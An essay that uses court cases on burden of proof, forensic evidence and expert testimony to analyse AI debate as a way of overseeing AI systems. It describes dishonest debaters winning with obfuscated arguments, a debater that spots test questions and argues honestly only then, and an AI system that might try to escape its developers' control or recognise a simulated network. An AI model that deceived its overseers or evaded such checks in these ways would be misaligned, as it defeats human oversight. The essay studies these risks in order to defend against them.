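A debate rule could leave out the defence of honest belief, because losing a debate is not a criminal punishment. But an honest debater who gives a long argument will sometimes make two slightly inconsistent statements. If every contradiction meant defeat, the procedure would lose completeness, and debaters would learn to say as little as possible.

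### The patient and the hunters

Courts can also put pressure on people who may know what happened by making them responsible for explaining it. In 1939 Joseph Ybarra had his appendix removed in a California hospital and woke up with a sharp pain near his right shoulder. The pain spread, and he eventually developed paralysis and wasting of the muscles around the shoulder. Two doctors who examined him thought an injury had caused his condition, and one specified pressure or strain between his shoulder and neck.

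Ybarra sued the doctors and nurses who had looked after him, but he had been unconscious and couldn't say which of them had hurt him, or how. The trial judge dismissed the case for that reason. The California Supreme Court reversed the dismissal in *Ybarra v. Spangard* in December 1944. It relied on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that allows a court to infer carelessness from an accident that would not ordinarily happen without it.

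Normally the doctrine applies when one defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. Ybarra could not show that, but the California Supreme Court said that everyone who had controlled his body or the equipment had the "burden of initial explanation". Ybarra lacked their access to the main evidence. Without that burden, the court reasoned, a patient in his position could recover nothing unless the staff voluntarily revealed who was responsible. The ruling makes silence risky even for innocent staff, which gives them a reason to say what they saw.

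The ruling did not decide that anyone was liable, and the justices expected that the trial might clear some of the defendants. It also could not guarantee a useful explanation, because if the injury came from how Ybarra was lying on the table, nobody may have noticed.

Four years later, in *Summers v. Tice* (1948), the same court considered a case in which nobody could establish the missing fact. Two hunters had carelessly fired their shotguns towards a companion at about the same time, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Even the hunters could not tell whose gun it had come from. The court said that each would be liable unless he could show that he had not caused the injury. Neither could show this, so both were held liable.

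In both cases the court shifted a burden to the defendants. This could pressure the doctors and nurses to disclose what they might have known. The hunters couldn't reveal whose pellet it was under any pressure, so in their case the ruling only decided who bore the loss. The justices had a good reason to put it on the hunters, because both had been careless and their companion had not.

A rule that a debater must explain any suspicious step or lose would work like the ruling for Ybarra if the debater were hiding the flaw. But a debater making an obfuscated argument has no explanation to give, so the rule would only determine who loses. The judge would also lack the California court's reason for ruling against the side that can't explain, because an honest debater with a long argument may be just as unable to show that every step is sound.

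### Questioning a copy of a debater

AI debate allows a form of cross-examination that no court can use. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system can save a copy of that debater for the opponent to question later. The copy has no access to anything said in the debate after it was saved. *Writeup* describes rules that let the opponent ask a question of up to 200 characters, get an answer with the same limit, and show the exchange to the judge.

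The 2019 team introduced this to deal with ambiguity. In a debate about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills out of the tub. "Displacement" means the space something takes up below the waterline, but "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air together. The displacement of the ice alone increases, but water would spill only if the total displacement increased, and it doesn't. Whichever half of the argument the honest debater attacked, the dishonest debater could switch to the meaning that made that half true.

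With cross-examination, the honest debater first asks a copy which meaning it intended. If the copy says it meant the ice alone, the honest debater attacks the step from there to the spilled water. If it says it meant the ice and the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that their displacement increases. If it refuses to answer, the honest debater can show the judge the evasion.

The dishonest debater might instead give different answers at different times. The opponent can put the same question to several fresh copies of the debater, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to show. If each copy has at least a one-in-two chance of giving the damaging answer, the chance that none of the ten gives it is at most 1 in 1,024. The judge then sees two conflicting answers and doesn't need to know which is true, much as under section 1623(c).

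A deposition has a similar purpose, since a lawyer can use the transcript to contradict what a witness says at trial. But a human witness remembers the deposition, can guess what the lawyers are trying to prove, and will give the same prepared answer each time. The debaters in the 2019 experiments were people, so the experiments could only approximate the questioning of copies. One method was to go back and replay the debate if a debater gave an unexpected answer. In another, which the team had not tested, a teammate would leave the room before the debate started and later stand in for the copy.

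In theory, cross-examination greatly expands the set of problems that debate can settle, from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP includes problems whose solutions are so long that checking one could take exponential time. The proof again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

According to *Writeup*, a dishonest debater who answers consistently has in effect committed to every detail of the argument in advance, so the honest debater can go straight to the flaw. This assumes that the honest debater knows where the flaw is. With an obfuscated argument, the honest debater doesn't know, even if the dishonest debater commits to every detail, defines every term and answers every question consistently. If Bob asks ten copies of Alice which half of her argument is weaker, all ten can truthfully say that they don't know.

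Cross-examination makes it harder for Alice to improvise, because copies of her might describe parts of the argument that she has not yet written, and their descriptions have to agree. But she can avoid contradictions by following a fixed method, such as always spreading the excess evenly in the counting problem. As long as her estimates are the same each time, all her copies will arrive at the same false totals.

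The method could also be unfair to honest debaters. A reader of *Writeup* pointed out that an opponent could ask a question so obscure and irrelevant that two copies of an honest debater would probably answer it differently. The Supreme Court had a similar concern for honest witnesses in Bronston's case. The 2019 team also saw a problem for training, because a debater benefits if its copies can coordinate with one another while the opponent, who is also a copy, can't predict them. The team compared this to two teams playing rock-paper-scissors when all the players are identical and teammates must make the same move. They thought such a game might have no stable strategy, which could make training erratic.

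### When each debater knows what the other knows

The proof for cross-examination also assumes that the debaters are copies of each other, so each knows how the other would answer any question. Irving sets a similar condition for debate in general, that a debater can inspect its opponent's thoughts or source material. In the mathematical model behind his work with Brown-Cohen, both debaters can use the same functions, which represent the rules of thumb that a trained model has learned.

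Such access would go further than any discovery order. The shop's lawyers can get the supplier's documents and question its engineers, but they can't read the engineers' thoughts, and the law protects much of what the supplier tells its own lawyers. With Irving's kind of access, Bob would know if Alice had noticed the faulty function while preparing her case.

Forced disclosure removes the cases in which one side hides what it knows, such as concealed emails or loans it knows are bad. It does not help with an obfuscated argument, because Alice's reasoning would tell Bob only that she chose sub-claims she was unsure about, and perhaps that she built the argument by repeatedly splitting claims. To use this, Bob would have to convince the judge, and an honest debater's reasoning may also be full of sub-claims it was unsure about.

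Rules modeled on legal discovery would matter mainly if one debater had searched a database or run a program and the other had not. A designer could then give both debaters the full record of those searches and results. But a much weaker debater might read all of its opponent's reasoning and still miss a flaw that the opponent understood.

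## Time, outside evidence and tests with known answers

Questioning can bring out only what a witness knows. If nobody knows where the flaw in an argument is, a long lawsuit still gives both sides more time to look for it. They may also find evidence from outside either side's argument, or test an expert's method on cases whose answers they already know. Extra time does little against an obfuscated argument, but outside evidence and known-answer tests can sometimes defeat one without anybody finding the flaw.

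### Ten times the effort

Suppose the shop's lawyers can afford to read 170,000 records, a tenth of a collection as large as the SEC's. With ten times the budget, they can read all 1.7 million. If the engineer's email is there, they will see it without spending more.

Suppose Bob can check 1,024 final claims, which is enough to find the flaw in any argument that Alice has split ten times. With ten times the effort, he can check 10,240. Each split doubles the number of claims, so the extra effort lets him handle only three more splits. Thirteen splits produce 8,192 claims, but fourteen produce 16,384, which is more than he can check.

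| Effort | Share of 1.7 million records read | Splits Bob can check completely |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 10% | 10 |
| 10 times as much | 100% | 13 |
| 100 times as much | 100% | 16 |
| 1,000 times as much | 100% | 19 |

In a debate that follows a single line of argument, Alice can cancel Bob's tenfold increase by writing four more splits. Irving describes debate as a way to evaluate a large computation faster than by following every branch, which takes exponential work. With an obfuscated argument, Bob is back to following every branch.

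Extra time is more useful when the argument can't grow. Courts stop a case from growing by setting deadlines, such as the one that Barr's report on the Full Throttle Bug missed. If Alice had to hand over all 1,024 final claims at the start, and each took an hour to check, Bob could check them all in about 26 weeks of full-time work. But such a rule works only for arguments short enough to write out in full.

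A designer could also run the same debate twice, giving Bob more computing power the second time, and see whether the verdict changes. That would expose arguments with flaws that Bob could find with somewhat more computing power. Such arguments may be common when the question is, for example, which of several designs is best. The test wouldn't help with RSA-2048, because even ten times the effort wouldn't bring anyone noticeably closer to the factors.

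### The edit history of a forged document

Craig Wright, an Australian computer scientist, claimed for years to be Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown person or group behind Bitcoin. The Crypto Open Patent Alliance (COPA) asked the High Court in London to declare that he was not. In *COPA v Wright*, Mr Justice Mellor (2024) ruled for COPA after 22 days of hearings. He found that Wright had lied "extensively and repeatedly" and had forged documents to support his claim.

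Part of Wright's case was highly technical. He said he had partly used LaTeX, a system that turns typed code into a formatted document, to write the 2008 paper that introduced Bitcoin. He had LaTeX files that he said produced an exact replica of the paper, down to the spacing between words. He argued that nobody could feasibly work out such code from the published paper, so having the files showed that he was the author.

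COPA didn't need to argue about how hard such code was to reconstruct, because Wright kept the files on Overleaf, a website for editing LaTeX. Overleaf had recorded his changes, apparently without his realising it. The record showed him adjusting the text, spacing and pictures over a week in November 2023 to make the output look more like the published paper. A group of Bitcoin developers, whom Wright was also suing, turned the record into an animation. Mellor called it "the digital equivalent of a video" of the forgery.

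Wright said he had made the changes while demonstrating the files to his solicitors, but those demonstrations took up just four frames of the animation. His Overleaf account was also new, as its number encoded a creation date of 8 August 2023.

In December 2023, Mellor ordered Wright to ask Overleaf for this record. Overleaf wouldn't give it directly to the developers, who had to apply to the court for an order making Wright consent. The complete version arrived on 16 February 2024, halfway through the trial. In AI debate, too, a record held by a third party is useful only if the judge or the honest debater can get it.

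Other records showed that more of Wright's documents were forged. The High Court of Justice's *Findings Regarding COPA's Pleaded Forgery Allegations* (2024) cover about 40 allegations, all of which Mellor upheld. Wright presented a copy of an old hard drive as a time capsule from October 2007. Experts for both sides agreed that someone had edited it in September 2023. The old computer ran Windows XP, but the copy contained a type of log introduced in a later version of Windows. An expert also recovered an earlier draft of one document from deleted files. The draft cited a paper from 2016, but the version Wright gave the court had a question mark in place of the date.

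Wright had also promised to prove his claim with bank statements, since he couldn't change a bank's records. He then produced screenshots that seemed to show a payment in 2008 for services Satoshi had used. COPA's expert, Patrick Madden, showed that the screenshots dated from 2018, when the bank's customers could no longer look up records from 2008.

Wright's case is still not an obfuscated argument, because he knew which documents he had forged and was concealing it. There were also many false documents. Mellor records that the two sides' experts examined 47 documents on which Wright relied and agreed that 32 had manipulated dates or were unreliable for other reasons. A random selection of three of the 47 would have had about a 97% chance of including at least one of the 32. In an argument with one false claim among 1,024, checking three claims at random would find the false one about 0.3%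 of the time.

Outside evidence about a particular statement therefore has the same limitation as a witness's testimony, because the honest debater must first know which statement to check. Wright made this easier for COPA because, when the experts challenged a document, he usually gave a new explanation or produced a new document that contained further claims an outsider could contradict. For example, he said his former solicitors had taken some screenshots of accounting records before 6 March 2020, and the solicitors replied that they had not received the login details until 9 March. Alice can defend an obfuscated argument without giving Bob more chances like these, because nearly everything she adds is true.

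Using evidence about the conclusion doesn't require anyone to choose the right statement. Mellor thought the real Satoshi would have had little difficulty proving it, for instance by moving some of the earliest bitcoins, which Satoshi is generally accepted to have created. Wright had not done this. A judge can give that fact weight without understanding LaTeX, disk images or the rest of the technical dispute.

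Mellor also remarked that the technology in the case was not especially difficult compared with some patent cases he had heard. The hardest parts concerned the evidence of forgery, which took a lot of work to assemble. Mellor says Madden's first report ran to about 970 pages, and that Madden served five more reports.

### A conspiracy that made little economic sense

General knowledge about the world can also count against a conclusion. Two American television makers, Zenith and National Union Electric, sued 21 Japanese or Japanese-owned companies in a case that reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Matsushita Electric Industrial Co., Ltd. v. Zenith Radio Corp.* (1986). They said the companies had conspired for about twenty years to sell televisions in the United States at artificially low prices, bear the losses until American firms went out of business, and then charge monopoly prices.

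The parties sent the Supreme Court a 40-volume appendix that supposedly contained only the essence of the evidence. But five of the nine justices thought the alleged plan made little sense. The companies would lose money immediately, and could gain only if they later held a monopoly long enough to recover their losses with interest. Each company would be tempted to let the others bear the losses. If the group eventually raised prices, new competitors would have a reason to enter the market.

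The plan also hadn't worked. Two decades after it had supposedly begun, Zenith and another American company, RCA, still had the two largest market shares, together about 40%. Neither lower court had found that the Japanese companies could charge monopoly prices. The majority called the lack of success "strong evidence that the conspiracy does not in fact exist".

They held that if a claim makes no economic sense, the party making it needs more persuasive evidence than usual to get to trial. This follows from ordinary reasoning about probability. Suppose some evidence is ten times as likely to appear if there is a conspiracy than if there isn't. That evidence should raise an initial estimate of 50% that there is a conspiracy to about 91%, but an initial estimate of 1% to only about 9%.

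The justices did find gaps in the plaintiffs' evidence. For example, some of it concerned agreements to keep prices up, which would have helped American competitors. So the plaintiffs' case was not an obfuscated argument either. But the point about plausibility would have counted against them even if nobody had found a gap.

An honest debater could argue in the same way. Barnes did so when she used conservation of energy against the claim about the two water pipes, although that law of physics is far more dependable than any generalisation about how businesses behave. Four U.S. Supreme Court justices dissented in the television case because they thought the court of appeals had adequately shown that the evidence as a whole raised a genuine question for trial. *An Economic Analysis of Matsushita* supports the majority's rejection of the alleged pricing plan but expresses less confidence that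 the outcome was right. Neither the Supreme Court nor the parties had offered much explanation of what the companies were doing instead, so the paper proposes three explanations of its own.

Relying on plausibility is riskier in AI debate, because the judge may have a poor idea of what is plausible and some correct answers will be surprising. A judge who demands extra proof of every surprising claim will reject some obfuscated arguments but also honest debaters who have discovered something new.

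### Overcharges that could not have happened

A known-answer test can discredit an argument by showing that the method behind it gives wrong results elsewhere. One example is *In re Rail Freight Fuel Surcharge Antitrust Litigation*, which the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit decided in 2013. Companies that shipped goods by rail accused the four largest American freight railroads of colluding on fuel surcharges. To sue as a group, they needed evidence that the alleged collusion had harmed the group's members generally. Their expert economist provided a statistical model that estimated how much the railroads had overcharged.

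The railroads pointed out that the model also calculated overcharges for shippers whose rates came from contracts made before the alleged collusion began. Collusion could not have raised those rates. The appeals court set aside the decision to let the shippers sue as a group and told the trial court to reconsider it.

The judges didn't have to work out which variable or assumption had caused the model's error. If its results showed harm where there could be none, they were weak evidence of harm to everyone else. This test comes closer than anything in Wright's case or the television case to what an honest debater needs against an obfuscated argument, because it can show that a result is unreliable without finding the faulty step.

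The test showed that the model was bad at measuring the effect of collusion, not that the railroads were innocent. It worked only because the court knew the right answer for one group of shippers, those with the old contracts. If those contracts had allowed the railroads to change their surcharges later, the model's result might have been correct.

A failed test is usually more informative than a passed one. A single clear failure can show that a method is unreliable, but a method that gives a wrong answer 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing all of 100 tests and about a 5% chance of passing all of 300. The prosecution in Caneiro's case could cite billions of comparisons, though even those could not rule out every kind of error.

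### Known-answer tests for debaters

A known-answer test can also help in the RSA-2048 debate, where the dishonest debater relies on claims about where the factors lie and the honest debater relies on a primality test. The judge can't factor RSA-2048, but can make similar numbers with known factors by multiplying pairs of large primes. The judge could make 20 such numbers and choose a dividing point for each so that the smaller factor is equally likely to be on either side. A fresh copy of the dishonest debater, which hasn't seen the rest of the debate, then has to say which side each smaller factor is on. A copy that can only guess has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting all 20 right. If it gets about half right, the judge learns that this debater can't tell where factors are, so its claims about RSA-2048 deserve little trust.

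The honest debater's method would pass a similar test. The judge could give the debater a mixture of primes and products of two primes, and the primality test would sort them correctly. The judge would then have a good reason to believe one debater over the other, without finding a factor or checking the proof. Barnes hopes for a way to tell whether a debater would have found a flaw if there had been one, and this is a limited version of that.

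The dishonest debater might evade this test if its copies say they don't know where the factors of the new numbers are, while the original insists that RSA-2048 is a special case. The judge would then need a reason to think the new numbers are as hard to factor as RSA-2048. That assumption is reasonable for numbers of the same size made in the same way, but equal difficulty would be much harder to show for two physics problems or two research plans. A designer would have to define what makes two problems similar enough before a debate procedure could rely on this kind of test.

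Researchers also use tests with known answers to evaluate debate as a whole. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) describes a trial on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, in which the debaters had a calculator and the judge did not. Because the correct answers were known, the researchers could measure whether each method of supervision rewarded honesty. Debate did significantly better than a single adviser arguing for one answer, and better than a simplified version of ordinary training on human feedback. However, a school maths problem takes only a few steps, so these results are little evidence about arguments with a thousand final claims.

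Human judges can be tested too. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) describes a study in which people debated questions about long stories. The judges saw only the excerpts the debaters quoted, and learned afterwards whether they had been right. After months of practice, their accuracy reached about 84%, but they still confidently chose the wrong answer to 6% or 7% of the questions.

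Bowman planned to train judges on many subjects where researchers can check the answers, then have them judge much harder and less familiar ones. He called it a big open question whether their skill would carry over. He also worried that people might have blind spots, kinds of argument that they keep misjudging however often someone corrects them. A test would reveal a blind spot only if it included that kind of argument.

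### A debater that recognises the test

The shippers' statistical model applied the same formula to old and new contracts and could not detect that it was being tested. An AI debater might infer from a question's wording or difficulty that the question is a test, and argue honestly only then. In that case, a perfect record on questions with known answers would be weak evidence of how it argues the rest of the time.

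Mixing test questions in with ordinary ones would make this harder. In the factoring example, the test questions could be very hard to spot, because a number that the judge made looks like any other product of two large primes. They would be easier to spot among questions at the edge of human knowledge, because people know the answers only to the test questions, so the two kinds are likely to differ in ways that a capable debater could notice. The tests would then be least reliable for the questions that most need a debate.

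### Experiments and later outcomes

In some debates the judge can run an experiment. If the debaters disagree about whether a perpetual motion machine is possible, they can narrow the dispute to what a particular experiment would show, and the judge can carry it out without understanding the rest of the physics. Bowman similarly wanted debaters to support factual claims with evidence, such as links to scientific papers or code that the judge could run.

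An obfuscated argument makes it hard to choose which experiment to run. If Bob guesses which claim to pursue, he will probably test a true one, and Alice's prediction will come out right. It is better to test the conclusion itself, if possible. In the payment dispute, the judge could send thousands of test payments through the whole program and look for a double charge. One double charge would refute Alice's claim that they can't happen, even if nobody could say which line of code caused it.

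A clean result is weaker evidence against a rare fault than against a common one. With 3,000 test payments, the chance of revealing a fault is about 95% if it affects one payment in a thousand, but 0.3% if it affects one in a million. The test payments must also resemble real ones, because the fault may appear only when a particular bank is slow or a customer has an unusual kind of card.

Other conclusions can be checked only by waiting. If the debaters disagree about whether a new coating will protect a bridge for ten years, the answer will come too late to decide the reward for that debate. Developers could still use late answers to audit the judge. If they followed up 300 randomly chosen rulings and found no mistakes, they could be about 95% confident that the error rate for rulings of that kind was below 1%. The audit would be weaker evidence about questions whose answers never become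 clear.

The debaters also need to agree in advance on what would count as a failed prediction. Zenith and its fellow plaintiff argued that the conspiracy was still going on, which would explain why the monopoly had not yet appeared. Without an agreed deadline, a dishonest debater can keep saying that the predicted result is still to come.

Sometimes no safe experiment is possible. Developers could give a new AI system access to their computer network to see whether it would try to escape their control, but they might find out too late to undo the damage. They could try a simulated network instead, but the system might recognise it. Buhl and colleagues limit one part of their safety case to "low-stakes contexts", where no single mistake does much harm and developers can learn from bad outcomes and correct the system through further training. Developers can't do this with a decision that they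 can make only once.

Distant consequences are hard to judge for a different reason. If a policy has its main effects in fifty years, many other things will have changed by then, and the judge may not be able to tell which changes the policy caused. The debaters can cite similar past policies, but they will then disagree about how similar those were. That disagreement could become another long argument with a flaw that neither debater can find.

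### Proofs that consult the outside world

Outside information also affects which methods of checking an AI system can work, even in theory. Theorists model it as an oracle, a source that answers questions but whose workings nobody can examine. The web is one example. A human judge is another, because anyone can ask for the judge's opinion but nobody can write out the process that produces it.

Without an oracle, a single untrusted AI system could in theory convince a quick checker of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, with no opponent. The method turns logic into arithmetic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "A and B" becomes A × B, and "A or B" becomes 1 − (1 − A)(1 − B). These formulas also work on numbers such as 3 and 5, which stand for neither true nor false.

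The extra values make errors easy to catch. Suppose the system gives the checker a false formula in one variable, in which the highest power is ten. The false formula can match the true one at no more than ten values, so if the checker picks one of a million possible values at random, the false formula has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing. A single error therefore shows up at almost every value the checker could pick, whereas in an obfuscated argument, repeated splitting hides the error among many true claims.

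The trick fails when the computation consults an oracle, such as a person. A checker can ask a person whether a bug report describes a double charge and get a yes or no, but it can't ask what the person would say if the report's truth value were 3. With a randomly chosen oracle, a single system can no longer prove everything in PSPACE to a quick checker.

Two competing debaters still can, because their method doesn't use this arithmetic. They take turns choosing which part of the problem to examine, and the judge consults the oracle only about what is left at the end. This is an advantage of debate, since almost any practical question depends on human judgment or facts about the world. But the proof again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't cover debaters who can't find the flaw.

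*How to Avoid Debate* shows that a single system can manage without an opponent in two settings that involve an oracle. In the first, the oracle has a simple mathematical form, so the arithmetic still works. In the second, the final answer stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. Checking whether most of 10,000 customer complaints mention double charges might fit the second setting if the result isn't close, but an argument that fails when one of 1,024 outside facts is wrong would not.

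Outside information can also be wrong in a consistent direction. Irving points out that if people are systematically biased, an evaluation based on their judgments can go wrong even when it follows every branch. He is particularly concerned about AI safety research, because people like to believe that a new safety scheme will work. Many organisations plan to use this kind of supervision to automate that research.

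## Who loses when nobody can find the flaw

A court has to decide a case even when the evidence is too hard to check. If nobody can find the flaw in an argument, the court needs a rule for who bears the loss, such as the one the California Supreme Court applied to the two hunters in *Summers v. Tice*.

Suppose a judge must rule on 100 long arguments in which nobody has shown a flaw, and 70 of them are honest. Accepting them all produces 30 mistakes, and rejecting them all produces 70. If only 30 are honest, the numbers are reversed. The better rule depends on how common hidden flaws are and which kind of mistake does more harm. In AI debate, the rule can also change how common hidden flaws are, because training rewards the arguments that win.

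American courts sometimes require the party relying on an argument to justify every step. In other situations, they require the opponent to identify the flaw, or let the opponent win without identifying it.

### Good grounds for every step

Courts come closest to checking every step when they decide whether a jury may hear an expert. The plaintiffs in *In re Paoli RR Yard PCB Litigation* (1994) blamed their illnesses on PCBs, the chemicals in Cooper and colleagues' invented trial. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that an expert needs good grounds for each step, including the last, which connects the science to the particular case. "Any step that renders the analysis unreliable" makes the testimony inadmissible, whether the expert chose a bad method or misapplied a good one.

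One of the plaintiffs' doctors asked the plaintiffs to mark their symptoms on a checklist and tested their blood and fat for PCBs. But he did not examine them or read their medical records, so he could not reliably say that they were ill. The appellate judges upheld the decision to exclude his testimony, and some of the plaintiffs lost their injury claims as a result.

The standard is milder than "any step" suggests. The Third Circuit said that an expert's grounds have to be good, but not perfect. A judge may let the jury hear an expert's conclusion even if the judge thinks the method has flaws and the conclusion is wrong. Doctors could also skip some of the usual tests. If X-rays show a broken arm and the patient says he fell off his bicycle, a doctor can name the cause without examining him. But if the defendants pointed to another likely cause of a plaintiff's illness, the plaintiff's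 doctor had to explain why PCBs were still a substantial cause, even if the doctor had done most of the usual tests.

The U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023) sets a similar standard for all federal courts. The party offering an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on enough facts, uses reliable methods, and applies them reliably to the case. The rule's drafters amended it in December 2023 because many judges had wrongly left some of these questions to juries. Their notes, printed with the rule, say that it does not require perfection. A judge doesn't have to make a finding about reliability if nobody objects to the expert.

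Judges still disagree about how closely to check each step. In the Second Circuit's *Rutledge v. Walgreen Co*, families claimed that taking acetaminophen (paracetamol) during pregnancy had caused autism or attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in their children. The trial judge excluded all five of their original experts. In July 2026, the appellate judges ruled that she should have admitted three of them, but took no position on whether the drug causes either condition.

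Lowenstein Sandler's *Rutledge v. Walgreen*, a law firm's account of this ruling under the amended rule, focuses on the epidemiologist Andrea Baccarelli. He had assessed autism and ADHD together, which the trial judge considered unreliable. The appellate judges accepted the combined assessment because he had explained his choice and epidemiologists often do the same outside court, though the judges thought a jury might still find it unconvincing. They upheld the exclusion of another expert, Stan Louie, who had not explained how he got from the studies he analysed to his conclusion about which doses and durations were risky.

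Louie's reasoning had a visible gap, but an obfuscated argument need not have one, because Alice supports each claim with further claims. In the example with ten splits, each of her 1,024 final claims is about 99.9% likely to be true. A judge who asks only whether there are good grounds for each claim will pass all of them, including the false one, so testing the steps separately is unsound.

A stricter judge could make Alice show that all her claims are true together. She would then lose with an obfuscated argument, but an honest debater would often lose with a long, correct one, so this version reduces completeness. Some newer debate procedures accept part of that reduction by requiring arguments that still hold despite small errors.

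A judge could instead accept an argument whenever it is more likely than not to be honest. But checking 50 of the 1,024 final claims without finding an error raises the judge's confidence by only about one percentage point, so the result depends almost entirely on what the judge believed beforehand. Alice wins if the judge was initially 50% confident that her argument was honest, and loses if the judge was 40% confident.

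After a judge admits an expert's testimony, the opponent can still challenge it at trial. The notes in the U.S. Code quote the U.S. Supreme Court as saying that the proper ways to attack "shaky but admissible evidence" are cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful instructions about the burden of proof. Cross-examination and contrary evidence work best when the opponent knows what is wrong with the testimony, so they add little protection against an obfuscated argument.

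Judges are not supposed to leave all the checking to the opponent, either. In *Cohen v. Cohen*, Judge Matey (2025) reviewed a lawsuit by a woman who said her father had sexually abused her as a child and that she had lost and later recovered her memories of it. Experts disagreed about such memories, and the trial judge let experts for both sides testify so that neither side would have an advantage. Applying the version of Rule 702 in force before the amendment, Matey wrote that a judge must still check an expert's testimony when the other side has its own expert. The Third Circuit found the daughter's expert unreliable, partly because one study he relied on had only 17 participants, and set aside her $1.5 million award.

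Matey could read the studies and see that they were too weak to support the expert's claims. AI debate is meant for questions where the judge often can't do this, so it has to rely on the opponent more than a court would.

### When every step passes and the argument fails

Evidence scholars have long argued about a similar difficulty, the conjunction problem, which is the subject of Schwartz and Sober's *The Conjunction Problem* (2017). *Death of Paradox* describes a claimant who shows a 60% chance that the defendant was at fault and a 60% chance that the defendant caused the injury. If the two are independent, the chance that both are true is only 36%. But judges tell jurors to consider each element of a claim separately, and jurors treat an element as established once they find it more likely than not, so the claimant wins.

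The gap grows with the number of steps. Suppose now that the statements of the supplier's twenty honest witnesses are each 96% likely to be true. Each statement easily passes a more-likely-than-not test, but if the statements are independent, the chance that all twenty are true is only about 44%.

| Independent steps | Chance that all hold if each is 96% likely | How likely each step must be for all to have a 50% chance |
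|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 71% |
| 5 | 82% | 87% |
| 20 | 44% | 96.6% |
| 100 | 1.7% | 99.3% |

A judge who accepts the steps one at a time can accept an argument that probably contains an error, so the procedure loses soundness. If the judge multiplies the probabilities instead, the procedure loses completeness, because a party with a true claim will often lose if the claim has many parts.

The instruction to jurors is less dangerous than the twenty-step example suggests, because it applies to elements such as fault and causation, and most claims have only a few elements. If all twenty statements concern causation, jurors can weigh them together before deciding that element.

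The steps also may not be independent. If each of the twenty is 96% likely, the chance that they all hold can be anywhere from 20%, if no two can be false at once, to 96%, if a single mistake would make them all false. The obfuscated argument with ten splits is the worst case of this, because one of its final claims is always false.

*Conjunction of Evidence and Multivalent Logic* (2014) responds to the problem by replacing ordinary logic with one that allows degrees of truth. In a common version, "A and B" is as true as the less true of its parts. Two elements that each have a value of 60% therefore have a combined value of 60%, which fits the instruction to jurors. But the same calculation would badly mislead a judge of AI debate, giving Alice's 1,024 claims a combined value of 99.9% although they can't all be true.

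Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo think that jurors mainly compare the two sides' explanations and choose the more plausible one, a theory called relative plausibility. Schachtman Law, which criticizes the theory in *The Relative Implausibility of Relative Plausibility* (2025), reports that it has a fair amount of support among American legal academics. In *Clarifying relative plausibility*, Allen and Pardo answered twenty commentaries on their work, partly to clarify how much the conjunction problem matters.

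Comparing explanations can help the claimant in the 60% example. There is a 36% chance that both elements are true, a 24% chance that only the first is, a 24% chance that only the second is, and a 16% chance that neither is. The claimant's explanation is the most likely of the four, even though the other three add up to 64%. The result therefore depends on whether the defendant must choose one alternative or can combine them.

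That choice would also decide many AI debates. In the twenty-step example, it is 24 times as likely that every step is true as that only the seventh is false. If Bob has to offer one specific alternative like this, he loses. If he only has to claim that there is a mistake somewhere, he has a 56% chance of being right and wins. But he would then also win against an honest debater whose twenty steps looked equally uncertain.

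Other scholars have defended the use of probability. Di Bello (2019), in *Plausibility and Probability in Juridical Proof*, interprets probabilistic standards of proof in a way meant to avoid the paradox. *Common problems of plausibility and probabilism* argues that the conjunction problem affects both probability theories and relative plausibility, but does not seriously threaten accuracy under either. This seems reasonable for an ordinary trial about a few related elements, but it is less reassuring for AI debate, where a dishonest debater can add steps until the problem becomes serious.

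### Making the accuser point to the code

Requiring the opponent to name the flaw protects honest debaters from losing just because their arguments are long. A lawsuit over the Linux operating system shows why a court might insist on this.

In March 2003, the software company SCO sued IBM, claiming that IBM had put protected material from the Unix operating system into Linux. SCO's executives told reporters they had already identified more than a million lines of Linux code that came from that material. Over the next two years, the court repeatedly ordered SCO to specify exactly which material it meant.

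SCO's final list, in December 2005, had 294 items. About two-thirds concerned methods and concepts rather than copied code, and SCO argued that it did not have to give lines of code for those. IBM objected to 198 items as too vague and said it might have to search every version of several operating systems to defend itself. One version each of three of those systems contained about 153 million lines in total.

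In her *Order Granting in Part IBM's Motion to Limit SCO's Claims* (2006), Magistrate Judge Brooke Wells of the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah struck out 187 of the 198 items. SCO had argued that IBM should know what it had contributed to Linux. Wells compared this to accusing someone of shoplifting, refusing to say what they had taken, and handing them a catalogue of everything in the shop.

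Nobody, including IBM, could test SCO's accusations without knowing which code SCO meant. If the code IBM had contributed was no longer in Linux, for example, the damages might be tiny instead of billions of dollars. An earlier owner might also have released some of the code under another licence, which could have weakened SCO's case.

Wells also had reason to think that SCO could have been more specific. The U.S. District Court for the District of Utah had no evidence that SCO was unable to comply, and SCO's public statements suggested that it could. SCO had also demanded specific lines of code from IBM. Wells noted that when courts find that a party did not wilfully disobey such an order, they usually emphasise that the party was unable to comply. An earlier order had allowed SCO to file a sworn statement about its efforts if it lacked the information.

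Wells spared three items about lessons from past failures because source code could not easily show those lessons. Eight others survived because SCO had supported them in enough detail. Pinsent Masons' *SCO's Linux lawsuit gutted by judge* reports that Judge Dale Kimball later adopted her order in full. Wells had stated that the order did not decide whether IBM had misused anything.

Bob, by contrast, knows that Alice's conclusion is false but can't identify the false claim, even if he is willing to. His chance of guessing correctly depends on how precisely the judge asks him to locate it. If he only has to say which half of her ten-split argument contains the flaw, a guess will be right 50% of the time. If he has to choose one of 32 equal parts, it will be right about 3% of the time, and for a single claim about 0.1%. Naming the correct half would still leave the judge with hundreds of claims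 to check.

A rule that makes Bob name the false claim therefore protects completeness but weakens soundness. It keeps an honest debater from losing to someone who merely expresses doubt, but it also lets a dishonest debater win whenever the flaw is too hard to find. Wells's order penalized SCO for withholding details, but in training for AI debate, the same rule would reward Alice for making the flaw in her argument impossible to find.

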